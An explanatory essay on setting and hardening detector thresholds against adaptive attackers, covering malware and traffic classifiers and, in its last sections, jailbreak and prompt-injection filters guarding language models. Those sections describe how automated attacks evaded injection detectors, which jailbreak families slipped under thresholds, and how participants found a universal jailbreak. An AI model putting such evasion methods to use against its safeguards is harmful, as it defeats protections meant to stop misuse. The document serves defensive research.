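The defender can plan for the worst case, an attacker who knows everything and uses the whole budget. A threshold that holds against this attacker also holds against anyone weaker with the same budget, and the defender doesn't have to guess what attackers want. The game's solutions are more fragile because they depend on that guess. Suppose the defender in the password example is strict 60% of the time, but 19 guesses are actually worth 15 to the attacker and do 15 units of harm. The attacker then prefers the strong attack, and the defender's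 average loss is 10.4, compared with only 9 if the defender always used the strict threshold.

The objection to worst-case planning is that it can flag many benign inputs, 37% of them in the model with normally distributed scores. Dritsoula and colleagues consider worst-case assumptions overly pessimistic in practice, and there is some evidence that few real attackers resemble the ones in research papers.

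Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics, which is why security teams have not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. They call for threat models that take the attacker's costs into account. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a company's phishing detector, the source of the cropped, masked and blurred webpages described earlier. According to Apruzzese's slides, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. (The NIST taxonomy gives a figure of 4,600.)

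This evidence is incomplete because a victim may never notice a successful evasion and could rarely tell how the attacker found it. The phishing samples came from close to the decision boundary, so they would not have included pages that fooled the detector completely. The data show that simple attacks near the boundary are common, but they do not establish that attacks with a large margin are rare.

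Similarly, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical. Outsiders do not have the model and usually cannot query it. They also can't change the features of network traffic freely, because the features depend on one another. The most practical attacks make simple changes without any knowledge of the detector.

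But an attacker can do a great deal without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best one and repeats. This is the same search as a gradient attack, but it chooses candidates less efficiently. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, random search evaded both PDF detectors at their default thresholds for all 500 files. The choice of threshold depends on whether attackers can tell that it has moved and have the resources to respond, however they find their changes.

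A defender can account for this by estimating how many attackers react. The next table shows the password example again, with the harm from reacting attackers scaled and the background costs unchanged.

| Reacting attackers, compared with the first example | Always lenient | Always strict | Strict 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many | 12.0 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| Half as many | 7.0 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
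| A fifth as many | 4.0 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| A twentieth as many | 2.5 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

The random policy is best as long as reacting attackers are at least about a third as common as in the first example. Below that, the harm from extra false alarms on strict days outweighs the benefit of being strict, and the defender should use the lenient threshold that suits everyone else.

To estimate how many attackers react to the threshold, a defender can lower it for a while and check the scores of attacks discovered later, for instance through user complaints. If the scores drop to just below the new threshold, attackers are reacting. If the scores stay where they were and the detector catches more attacks, most of the attacks are stale or blind, and even a small reduction may be worth keeping.

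## How can a detector be improved so that the threshold matters less?

A defender can also change the detector so that an attacker with the same budget can't lower the score as far, whereas moving the threshold, randomising it or adding a review band leaves the score unchanged. If the score drop A is small, the defender can cancel it by lowering the threshold slightly, which flags few additional benign inputs.

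But a smaller A is useless if the detector also gets worse at separating the two classes. For example, halving every weight of a linear detector halves both A and the gap between malicious and benign scores. The next table uses the model with normally distributed scores, where D is the number of standard deviations between the average benign and malicious scores.

| Detector | D | A | FNR at 1% FPR, no attack | FNR at 1% FPR, under attack | FPR needed for an FNR of 4.7% under attack |
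|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2 | 4.7% | 63% | 37% |
| Smaller A, same D | 4 | 1 | 4.7% | 25% | 9.2% |
| Smaller A, slightly smaller D | 3.5 | 1 | 12% | 43% | 20% |
| Smaller A, much smaller D | 3 | 1 | 25% | 63% | 37% |

The results under attack depend only on D − A. The last detector has half the score drop of the original, but it does no better under attack and misses five times as much malware when nobody attacks.

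### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a detector using inputs that an attack has already altered. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss, a measure of how wrong the detector is on each labelled example. Adversarial training looks for the parameters with the lowest average *worst-case* loss:

minimise over θ the average of [the maximum of loss(θ, x′, y) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε],

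where y is the correct label. The inner maximisation is a margin-maximising attack, and the outer minimisation is the defender's response to it. In practice, training alternates between the two:

1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Run a short attack on each one, within the budget ε, against the current detector.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered examples.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated detector.

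A malware defender can attack only the malicious examples and leave the benign ones alone. (Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, covered earlier, changes step 3 so that the network becomes less confident about altered inputs.)

The cost on clean inputs arises because some useful features are easy to change. Suppose a detector has two independent features. The first is higher by 6 on average in malicious files, with a standard deviation of 2. The second is higher by only 0.5, but its standard deviation is 0.125, so it separates the classes better. An attacker who can lower each feature by 0.5 removes the whole difference in the second feature and only a twelfth of the difference in the first. The best detector under attack therefore ignores the second feature. At an FPR of 1%, the error rates are:

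| Features used | FNR, no attack | FNR under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both, with the best weights for clean files | 0.4% | 75% |
| First only | 25% | 34% |

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much of the malware comes from attackers who can change the second feature.

The loss in ordinary detection also depends on which examples the defender attacks during training. In Li and colleagues' tests on AdvDA, adding attacked versions of older malware to the training more than halved the ordinary detection rate. The search in step 2 is also only approximate for a neural network, so a better attack may still lower the score by more than the detector learned to resist.

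### Spreading weight evenly over the features

For a linear detector, the inner problem of adversarial training (finding the attacker's best change) can be solved exactly: the best attack lowers every malicious score by A. If the budget limits the total change across all features, A is ε times the largest weight. Adversarial training therefore tends to reduce the largest weight and make the detector rely more on the others.

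Suppose a malicious file scores 10, the threshold is 6, and the attacker can add any of ten harmless features. In one detector, the weights are −3, −2, −1 and −1 for four of the features and −0.5 for each of the other six. In the other, every feature has a weight of −1. The weights add up to −10 in both detectors, so adding all ten features lowers the file's score by the same amount.

| Features added | Score, uneven weights | Score, even weights |
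|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker needs two additions to evade the first detector and five to evade the second. If the attacker can make ten additions, the distribution of the weights makes no difference. It also doesn't help against an attacker who can change every feature by a small amount, because A then depends on the sum of the weights. Spreading the weights evenly can also make a detector less accurate, since some features are better evidence than others.

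In 2019, Demontis and colleagues published SEC-SVM, a linear detector of Android malware that limits the size of each weight. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, compared it with DREBIN, a similar detector without the limit. Their strongest attacker could insert up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps and evaded both detectors every time. SEC-SVM also did slightly worse than DREBIN on unaltered apps. These results fit the bottom row of the table, but they don't show how SEC-SVM would do against an attacker who can make only a few additions.

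### Detectors whose score cannot fall when content is added

Many attackers add harmless content because removing anything might break the malware. Adding content can't lower a monotone detector's score, so A is zero for an attacker who can only add. The additions don't help the attacker evade detection at any threshold, no matter how much the attacker adds or knows about the detector.

The simplest way to build a monotone detector is to forbid negative weights in a linear one. The drawback is that nothing can then count as evidence that a file is benign. Suppose a malicious app and a benign messaging app both request permission to send texts, and the benign one also has an ordinary address book. A monotone detector must score the benign app at least as high as the malicious one, so it can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the benign one. According to Herzog and colleagues, an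 earlier monotone detector for Windows programs lost about 13% of its detection rate in this way.

MALSETS, the detector that Herzog and colleagues propose, tries to reduce this loss by using more of the information in each app. Android detectors commonly describe an app by a set of text strings, such as its permissions, the system functions it calls and the web addresses it contains. They usually keep only strings from a fixed list chosen during training. A list of 10,000 covered just 27% of the strings in a typical app from the test period. MALSETS reads all of them:

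1. A general-purpose text model turns each string into a list of 3,072 numbers.
2. A small neural network reduces each list to 200 numbers, none of them negative.
3. For each of the 200 positions, MALSETS keeps the largest value that any string produced.
4. It multiplies the 200 results by weights that cannot be negative and adds them up to get the score.

Suppose there are two positions instead of 200, and an app's strings produce (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4). The largest values in each position are (0.9, 0.4), so with weights of 2 and 1 the score is 2.2. If the attacker adds a string that produces (0.5, 0.7), the largest values become (0.9, 0.7) and the score rises to 2.5. The network in step 2 can compute any function of each string, because only the last two steps have to be monotone.

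Reading every string also makes it less likely that a benign app contains all the same evidence as a malicious one. Herzog and colleagues found such a benign app for 32% of malware with the list of 10,000 strings, 14% with a list of 100,000 and 3% with all strings.

### Thirty months of tests

The tests used 224,965 apps from the Google Play store, about a tenth of them malicious. Herzog and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least two antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, used the first half of 2022 for tuning, and reported results for the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. Every month, they updated each detector with labels for 400 new apps, normally those with the least certain predictions. In practice analysts would label these apps, but the researchers simulated this step using the known labels.

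F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of malware caught. Without an attack, MALSETS had an F1 of 38.4%, higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison. But an otherwise identical version without the monotone final step reached 48.1%.

The researchers then tried five attacks, which ranged from inserting code at random to choosing each insertion with full knowledge of the detector. None evaded MALSETS or the other monotone detectors, as monotonicity guarantees. The strongest attack evaded most of the non-monotone detectors in nearly every case.

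The monthly retraining in those tests excluded the attacked apps, but two further tests included them. In the first, the attacker stopped as soon as the detector classified the app as benign. Such an app tends to lie close to the boundary, so its classification is likely to be uncertain enough for the detector to send it to the analysts. In the second, the attacker continued until the classification also seemed certain enough to avoid this, based on the average cut-off over the previous six months. These are roughly the boundary-crossing and margin-maximising attackers, except that the second stops at a chosen margin.

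The evasion rates below are for the strongest attack and count only malware that the detector had flagged before the attack. F1 also reflects malware that the detector missed before the attack. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | F1, no attack | Evasion, attacked apps left out of retraining | Evasion, attacker stops at boundary | F1 | Evasion, attacker continues | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
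| DREBIN (linear) | 30.5 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| SEC-SVM (linear, limited weights) | 26.9 | 100 | 85.8 | 5.5 | 90.0 | 3.4 |
| DREBIN+ (linear, monotone) | 23.6 | 0 | 0 | 23.6 | 0 | 23.6 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 38.1 | 100 | 80.7 | 9.1 | 82.9 | 5.4 |
| MonoGBT (decision trees, monotone) | 23.9 | 0 | 0 | 23.9 | 0 | 23.9 |
| DRMD (neural network) | 43.6 | 100 | 26.0 | 32.3 | 20.7 | 34.1 |
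| MALSETS without the monotone step | 48.1 | 96.5 | 24.5 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| MALSETS | 38.4 | 0 | 0 | 38.4 | 0 | 38.4 |

Continuing past the boundary did not reliably help the attacker. It raised the evasion rate slightly against LightGBM and SEC-SVM but lowered it against DRMD. Against the version of MALSETS without the monotone step, the evasion rate stayed the same, but F1 fell by more than six points.

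The monotone step lowers F1 by nearly ten points when nobody attacks. When every malicious app comes from the strongest attacker and the detector learns from some of the attacked apps, the step raises F1 by two to eight points. A defender who faces few such attackers, and can label the attacks quickly, may therefore do better without the step. F1 also depends on the threshold and the base rate, so the ranking might change if the detectors were compared at the same low FPR.

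Making only the last layer of an ordinary neural network monotone isn't enough to stop evasion. Herzog and colleagues tried this on DeepDrebin, whose first layer adds up positive and negative weights for the strings. F1 fell from 37.5% to 17.5%, and the strongest attack still succeeded every time, because added strings could cancel the malicious evidence before it reached the last layer. Making every layer monotone stopped the attacks but reduced F1 to 13.1%.

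### Removing and rewriting content

The guarantee fails if the attacker can remove or disguise a suspicious string. In the two-position example, hiding the string that produces (0.9, 0.1) leaves (0.2, 0.4) and cuts the score from 2.2 to 0.8. Renaming something has the same effect because it removes one string and adds another. Keeping only the largest value may make this attack easier, because a single string can account for much of the score. Herzog and colleagues did not test removal or code obfuscation, and they describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem.

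A monotone detector also makes it easy to cause false alarms. An attacker can add suspicious strings to a harmless app, and nothing else in the app can lower its score. If such apps enter the training data with benign labels, they may poison the detector.

### Certificates

Testing a detector with attacks gives a lower bound on A, while a certificate proves an upper bound that holds for every possible attack within the stated budget.

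Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, certify a malware detector against any edits to a file's bytes, including deletions and replacements. The method works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the file, deleting each byte of each copy at random with probability p.
2. Run an ordinary detector on every copy.
3. Use the share of copies it flags as the score, and flag the file if this share reaches the threshold t.

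Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. With probability p^r, a copy has lost all of those bytes, and it is then identical to a copy of the original file with the same bytes deleted. The attack can affect only the remaining copies, so

A ≤ 1 − p^r.

Huang and colleagues prove that this limit also covers insertions and deletions. Deleting more bytes makes the limit tighter but leaves the detector less of the file to examine. They tested this on MalConv at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.5%. In the table, a file's certified radius is the largest number of edits proven not to change its classification.

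| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy, no attack | Limit on A for 128 edits | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | none | none |
| 99% | 98.1% | 0.72 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 0.47 | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 0.12 | 688 |

Surprisingly, a detector can work on half a percent of a file. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is possible because 1,000 partial copies together cover nearly all of the file, and because signs of malware may occur in many places. Accuracy fell more on a second dataset, where deleting 99% of the bytes reduced it from 98.9% to 86.9%.

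### How the threshold changes a certificate

If the detector flags every copy of a malicious file, the score starts at 1, and the file stays flagged as long as p^r is at least t. A lower threshold therefore allows more edits before the file can escape detection. The same edits can raise a benign file's score from 0 to as much as 1 − p^r, so a lower threshold also means it takes fewer edits to make a false alarm possible. The table shows the median certified radius with 99.5% of bytes deleted.

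| Threshold t | Malicious files | Benign files |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 137 | 137 |
| 0.1 | 455 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 578 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 582 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 506 | 0 |

The FPR stayed at 0.5% in every row and the FNR at about 7%, but each time Huang and colleagues lowered t, they also adjusted the threshold of the detector inside the system so that it flagged fewer individual copies. This adjustment probably explains why the malicious radius stops growing. At t = 0.005, a file with every copy flagged would have a radius of 1,057, but the median radius was less than half of that.

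The defender has given up protection for benign files to gain protection against evasion. This usually makes sense for malware detection because few attackers want a benign file flagged, but it would help someone who wants to flood a review queue.

For inputs made of continuous numbers, such as images, the exchange is exact. The detector adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies and again uses the share flagged as its score. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the certified distance for a flagged input as

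σ(Φ⁻¹(s) − Φ⁻¹(t)),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses the function Φ used earlier, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. On the scale of Φ⁻¹(s), a change of length ε can lower the score by at most ε/σ. With σ = 1, lowering t from 0.5 to 0.1 increases the certified distance of a malicious input that scores 0.95 from 1.64 to 2.93. A benign input that scores 0.02 loses the same 1.28, and its distance falls from 2.05 to 0.77.

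### How useful are the guarantees?

A radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file in Huang and colleagues' test. It covers the typical size of two published attacks that edit file headers, but other attacks change tens of thousands or millions of bytes. However, the certificate also covers edits that would break the malware, so the detector may resist real attacks well beyond its certified radius. In tests with six published attacks and no limit on edits, the certified detector was harder to evade than the ordinary one for four of the attacks.

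Certificates also take a lot of computation. With 95% of bytes deleted, certifying about 13,900 test files took 65 hours of computing time, whereas the ordinary detector classified them in five minutes.

A fixed deletion rate of 99.5% leaves about 50 bytes of a 10,000-byte file, which may be too few to classify it. *AdaptDel* (2025) varies the rate with input length and achieves a better balance between accuracy and certified radius over a wider range of inputs.

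Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, work with features instead of bytes. They divide 2,381 features of a Windows program into groups of about 50, set a random fifth of the groups to zero and add noise to some of the rest. The detector classifies 50 versions altered this way and takes a majority vote. They aim to detect malware that rewrites its own code without changing what it does. Such rewriting can easily involve more edits than RS-Del can certify.

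Fifty votes give only a weak guarantee. Even if all of them agree, a 95% interval of the kind Giri and colleagues use shows only that at least about 93% of all possible copies would get the same result. That interval is also approximate, while Delattre and colleagues use an exact one with 10,000 copies. A limit on how far the features change is also hard to translate into a limit on what the attacker can do, because one edit to a program can alter many features.

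### Retraining on observed attacks

A defender can also collect attacks that have already happened, label them correctly and retrain. Unlike adversarial training, this doesn't require a good model of the attacker in advance, but the defender can respond only after an attack has happened. In the Android tests, retraining reduced evasion of DRMD from 100% to 26% but didn't reduce evasion of the linear DREBIN.

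In *NETGUISE*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) repeated the cycle four times with a classifier that identifies encrypted internet traffic from the first 30 packets of a connection. In their test case, the classifier belongs to a censor who blocks some applications and allows others. Evasion succeeds when the classifier mistakes a blocked application's traffic for that of a particular allowed application. A false positive occurs when the censor blocks an allowed application's traffic.

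In each round, the attacker trained a new attack against the current classifier. The researchers then gave the altered connections their true labels, mixed them with an equal number of original ones, and trained a new classifier from scratch.

| Rounds of retraining | Evasion rate | Fall since the previous round, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | – |
| 1 | 62.8% | 19.6 |
| 2 | 52.4% | 10.4 |
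| 3 | 46.8% | 5.6 |
| 4 | 43.5% | 3.3 |

Each round of retraining helped less than the one before. Wu and colleagues explain that retraining removes the most obvious attacks first, and the remaining ones look more like legitimate traffic. To catch those, the classifier would have to move its boundary further into the region of allowed applications, which risks blocking them. A stricter threshold has the same problem. Wu and colleagues present this as a risk, not as a measured rise in the FPR.

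The rates for this attacker are an upper bound, because the attacker could see all 30 packets before altering any of them. An attacker who had to alter each packet as it passed succeeded only about 33% of the time on the same dataset, before any retraining. But the results may also overstate how well retraining works. The altered traffic used to train each new classifier came only from the latest round, so an attacker who returned to an older method might have succeeded more often.

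The researchers made four changes to the information the classifier uses. Two reduced evasion about as much as four rounds of retraining, and the other two reduced it much more. F1 again measures clean performance.

| Classifier | Clean F1 | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 packets, all features | 97.2% | 82.4% |
| First 50 packets | 98.8% | 43.6% |
| First 100 packets | 97.7% | 26.1% |
| First 30 packets, without packet sizes | 62.1% | 42.3% |
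| First 30 packets, directions only | 41.5% | 2.7% |

Waiting for 100 packets delayed the decision and required more memory, but hardly affected accuracy. The attacker in this test still altered only the first 30 packets, and one who altered more packets would probably succeed more often. Restricting the classifier to packet directions, which the attacker could not change, removed almost all of the attacker's influence over the score, but also removed most of the information the classifier needed to tell applications apart.

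## Do the same trade-offs hold for filters that guard language models?

Companies that offer language models often add a filter, which is a classifier that scores prompts, responses or both and blocks any that score at or above a threshold. Some filters look for misuse, such as a request for help making a weapon. Others look for prompt injections, often hidden in a document that the model will read. A false positive here is a harmless request that the system refuses. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have prevented.

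*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters built at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One filter scores the prompt. Another scores the response after each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, and stops the response as soon as the score crosses the threshold. A long harmless answer therefore gives the filter many chances to stop it by mistake. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), averages over recent tokens, so one odd word is less likely to stop an answer.

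### Text has no natural perturbation budget

A tester can measure how much an attacker changed a PDF by counting the added keywords. Text has no agreed equivalent, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while two requests for the same thing may have no words in common. Without a budget for the attacker's changes, the score drop A has no clear value, so nobody can calculate how far the threshold would have to fall to cancel it.

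The attacker still has to get something useful from the model, but disguising a request can make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of disguise to a test of advanced science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They worry that attackers will find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

*Confidently Wrong* found a similar trade-off for prompt injections. An automated attacker that could see the detector's score raised the miss rate of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 detector from 59% to 99%. But the altered injections worked on the target model only 15% of the time, compared with 39% for the originals. The attacker used a simple search, and a better one might make the injections less likely to fail.

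### Thresholds set on the wrong prompts

A threshold set for a fixed FPR produces that rate in live traffic only if the harmless prompts used to set it resemble that traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such thresholds are for four detectors that use a language model's internal activity to spot jailbreaks, across four language models and twelve families of published jailbreaks.

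The researchers first set thresholds for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then measured the FPR on prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, had an FPR between 11.6% and 27.2% on the real prompts, depending on the language model. The researchers then used real prompts to set new thresholds, aiming for FPRs of 5% and 1%.

The table gives the results for Llama-2, an open model from Meta. Each cell shows the FPR on a separate set of 500 real prompts, followed by the average share of attacks detected across the twelve families.

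| Detector | Set on real prompts, 1% budget | Set on real prompts, 5% budget | Set on curated prompts, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 1.4% / 12.5% | 5.4% / 57.0% | 23.6% / 96.5% |
| GradSafe | 1.0% / 22.0% | 4.4% / 69.7% | 7.8% / 77.5% |
| HiddenDetect | 1.2% / 7.9% | 4.4% / 48.8% | 7.8% / 62.0% |
| Linear probe | 1.2% / 36.3% | 4.0% / 70.5% | 19.8% / 95.4% |

Someone who tested MTK only on curated prompts would conclude that it catches 96.5% of attacks at an FPR of 5%. At the same threshold, it would refuse nearly a quarter of harmless prompts from real users. Curated prompts scored lower than real ones, so the threshold set on them was much stricter than intended. The small sample does not explain the high FPR, because thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts gave a lower FPR.

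At the 1% budget, none of these detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average with any of the four language models. Five percent of harmless prompts is probably too many for a public chatbot to refuse, so the 1% results are more relevant in practice, though even 1% may be too many.

### Protection varies by type of attack

Detection rates varied widely around these averages. With the 5% budget on Llama-2, MTK caught 96% of one family of jailbreaks and 3% of another. The attackers in this study submitted known jailbreaks and did not adapt to the detector. But an attacker who learned which family the detector misses could evade it much more often than average without designing a new jailbreak.

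For one family of attacks, MTK detected 11.4% at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at an FPR of 7.6%, so a slightly stricter threshold would have stopped the whole family. The attacks' scores were bunched just below MTK's threshold, although nobody had aimed them at it. The low detection rate is not explained by the fact that every prompt in the family made the same underlying request. When Tehabsim and colleagues used the same disguise for 850 different requests, MTK caught 11.2% of them, and when they removed part of the disguise, it caught 93.5%.

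The area under the ROC curve for this family was high, at 0.942. If all the attacks in a family have nearly the same score, the area is the share of harmless prompts that score lower. An area of 0.942 then means that the detector catches almost none of the attacks until the FPR reaches about 5.8%, and almost all of them after that. The exact FPR at which this jump occurs is uncertain, since the difference between 5.4% and 7.6% is only 11 of the 500 harmless prompts.

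Changing the detector can also move a family's scores across the threshold. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with examples resembling the family above, and reset the threshold to keep the 5% budget. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the target family and cut the average for the others from 47% to less than 10%. A defender who repairs one gap therefore needs to retest all the other families.

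### How far below the threshold are the missed attacks?

A stricter threshold is most useful if missed attacks score just below the old one. *Confidently Wrong* tested this for ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2, which output the probability p that an input is an attack. It set each threshold for an FPR of 1% on one set of harmless prompts, then kept it fixed for other kinds of input. Its measure of severity is

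S = the average of 1 − p over all missed attacks.

If S is close to 1, the detector gave the attacks it missed a very low probability of being attacks. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but S was always between 0.99 and 1.00.

S would be high even for attacks that scored just below the threshold, because the thresholds were tiny, between 0.004 and 0.028. With a threshold of 0.004, for example, every missed attack has an S above 0.996, so a high S does not show that the misses were far from the threshold. The paper acknowledges this and adds a more useful comparison. Missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, which were 2 to 30 times lower than the threshold.

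The misses were therefore not all borderline, but their distance from the threshold varied widely. A drop from 0.028 to 0.001 changes the detector's internal score about as much as a drop from 0.5 to 0.03, while a drop from 0.004 to 0.002 changes it only a fifth as much.

How many more harmless inputs a stricter threshold flags depends on how many score between the old threshold and the new one. The next table compares two thresholds for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on injections hidden in documents. Some injections contained harmful material, such as a scam, and others only told the language model to do something other than its task.

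| Threshold | Harmless documents flagged | Harmful material, missed | Change of task, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 1% | 68% | 96% |
| 0.004 | 14.5% | 22% | 69% |

The stricter threshold catches most of the first kind, but it flags more than one harmless document in seven and still misses most of the second kind. ProtectAI-v2 did worse. The area under its ROC curve on these documents was only 0.42 to 0.44, so a random injection usually scored lower than a random harmless document, and changing the threshold cannot correct that ordering.

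*Confidently Wrong* also tested a general language model as a judge, asking it whether each input contained an injection. On the change-of-task injections, the area was 0.909, but the judge missed 80.5% of them. The threshold was too lenient, since it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents instead of the intended 1%. The paper attributes the misses to the threshold alone because the scores separate the two classes, but an area of 0.909 doesn't guarantee good detection at a low FPR, as the MTK results show. If the judge's scores followed the normal model used earlier, it would still miss about 67% of these injections at an FPR of 1%, and 27% at 10%.

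A review band just below the threshold would also miss many injections, because they look as safe to the detector as ordinary documents.

### Attack success and refusals at Anthropic

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype with very strict thresholds. In more than 3,000 hours of testing, 183 active participants failed to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude's website traffic, so Anthropic could not have used it for an ordinary product.

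They then expanded the list of permitted topics, added training data and reset the thresholds. They tried many combinations of thresholds for the prompt and response filters and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within limits on false positives for three kinds of harmless prompt. This is much like the fixed-FPR comparisons of malware detectors. The table shows attack success and refusals.

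| System | Attacks tested | Success without filters | Success with filters | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Sample from the human testing | 14% | 0.5% | about 44% |
| Improved version, same subject | Same sample | 14% | below 0.5% | about 1.74% |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | Generated automatically | 86% | 4.4% | 0.38 points more than without filters |

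The first two rows suggest that the improved version cut refusals by a factor of 25 without letting more attacks through. However, the participants had designed those attacks for the prototype, and people who could test the improved version might have found others that got through.

The increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that it was not statistically significant. But Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would be refused more often than most users.

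Anthropic then invited the public to attack a filtered model for a week in February 2025, keeping the filters unchanged throughout. In the main group of 339 participants, who held more than 300,000 chats, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Very few attempts succeeded, but attackers can retry and reuse whatever works. Anthropic points out that it could normally investigate users who repeatedly trigger the filters and update the filters in response.

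Cunningham and colleagues later compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the target questions.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter that scores the response together with the prompt | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
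| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, using the model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The second design had about half the vulnerability rate and refusals of the first, which suggests a better ROC curve and not just a different threshold. The last design had the lowest vulnerability rate, but one vulnerability is very little evidence. At the first design's rate, 198,000 independent attempts would produce one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time.

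For the first two designs, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Refusal rates on live traffic were below 0.1%, unlike with the thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set on curated prompts. Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The rebuilt version of the older design, at 0.073%, is probably a fairer comparison.

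### A milder response permits a stricter threshold

In the final design, the first stage flags about 5.5% of traffic. If it refused all of this, users would see about 110 times as many refusals as they do now. Instead, it sends the flagged exchanges to a classifier that needs more computation, and the system combines the two scores to make a decision. A false positive at the first stage uses some computing time, so the defender can tolerate many more of them.

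This follows from the expected-cost formula, in which the best threshold depends on K, which is proportional to the cost of a false positive. Suppose the system answers flagged requests with a weaker model instead of refusing them, and that this is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal. The table applies this to the earlier model under attack, where a miss is 267 times as bad as refusing a harmless request and there are a million harmless requests for every thousand harmful ones. It assumes that the weaker model gives attackers no useful help.

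| Response to flagged requests | Threshold | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1.66 | 4.8% | 37% | 146,000 |
| Use weaker model, same threshold | 1.66 | 4.8% | 37% | 103,000 |
| Use weaker model, best threshold | 0.51 | 31% | 6.8% | 49,000 |

The milder response reduces the loss even if the threshold stays the same, but also making the threshold stricter reduces it further. If the weaker model still enabled a fifth of the harm, flagging a harmful request would be less valuable, and the best threshold would rise slightly, to 0.62.

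Anthropic adopted this approach in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the system passed flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. It did the same for suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic said it had tuned the filters conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It argued that an answer from the weaker model is a far better experience than a refusal.

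Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the extra strictness a "safety margin". The filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a minor jailbreak may unlock only those. This follows from the earlier rule that an attack lowering a score by A succeeds if the original score was below t + A. With A = 2, lowering t from 2.33 to 0.51 reduces that limit from 4.33 to 2.51. If the most dangerous requests have the highest scores, they stay blocked. A universal jailbreak, which lowers nearly every score by a large amount, would still get through.

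Amazon researchers reported a bypass that month, which Anthropic considers a minor jailbreak of this kind because weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless coding requests, though Anthropic did not say how many more. The 99% figure applies to a known method, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block attackers who adapt.

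The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 initially handed off almost every request. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmless biology and retrained the classifier, which reduced these switches by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic checked that the new version still generally flags dangerous research but gave no miss rate, so the effect on security is hard to judge.

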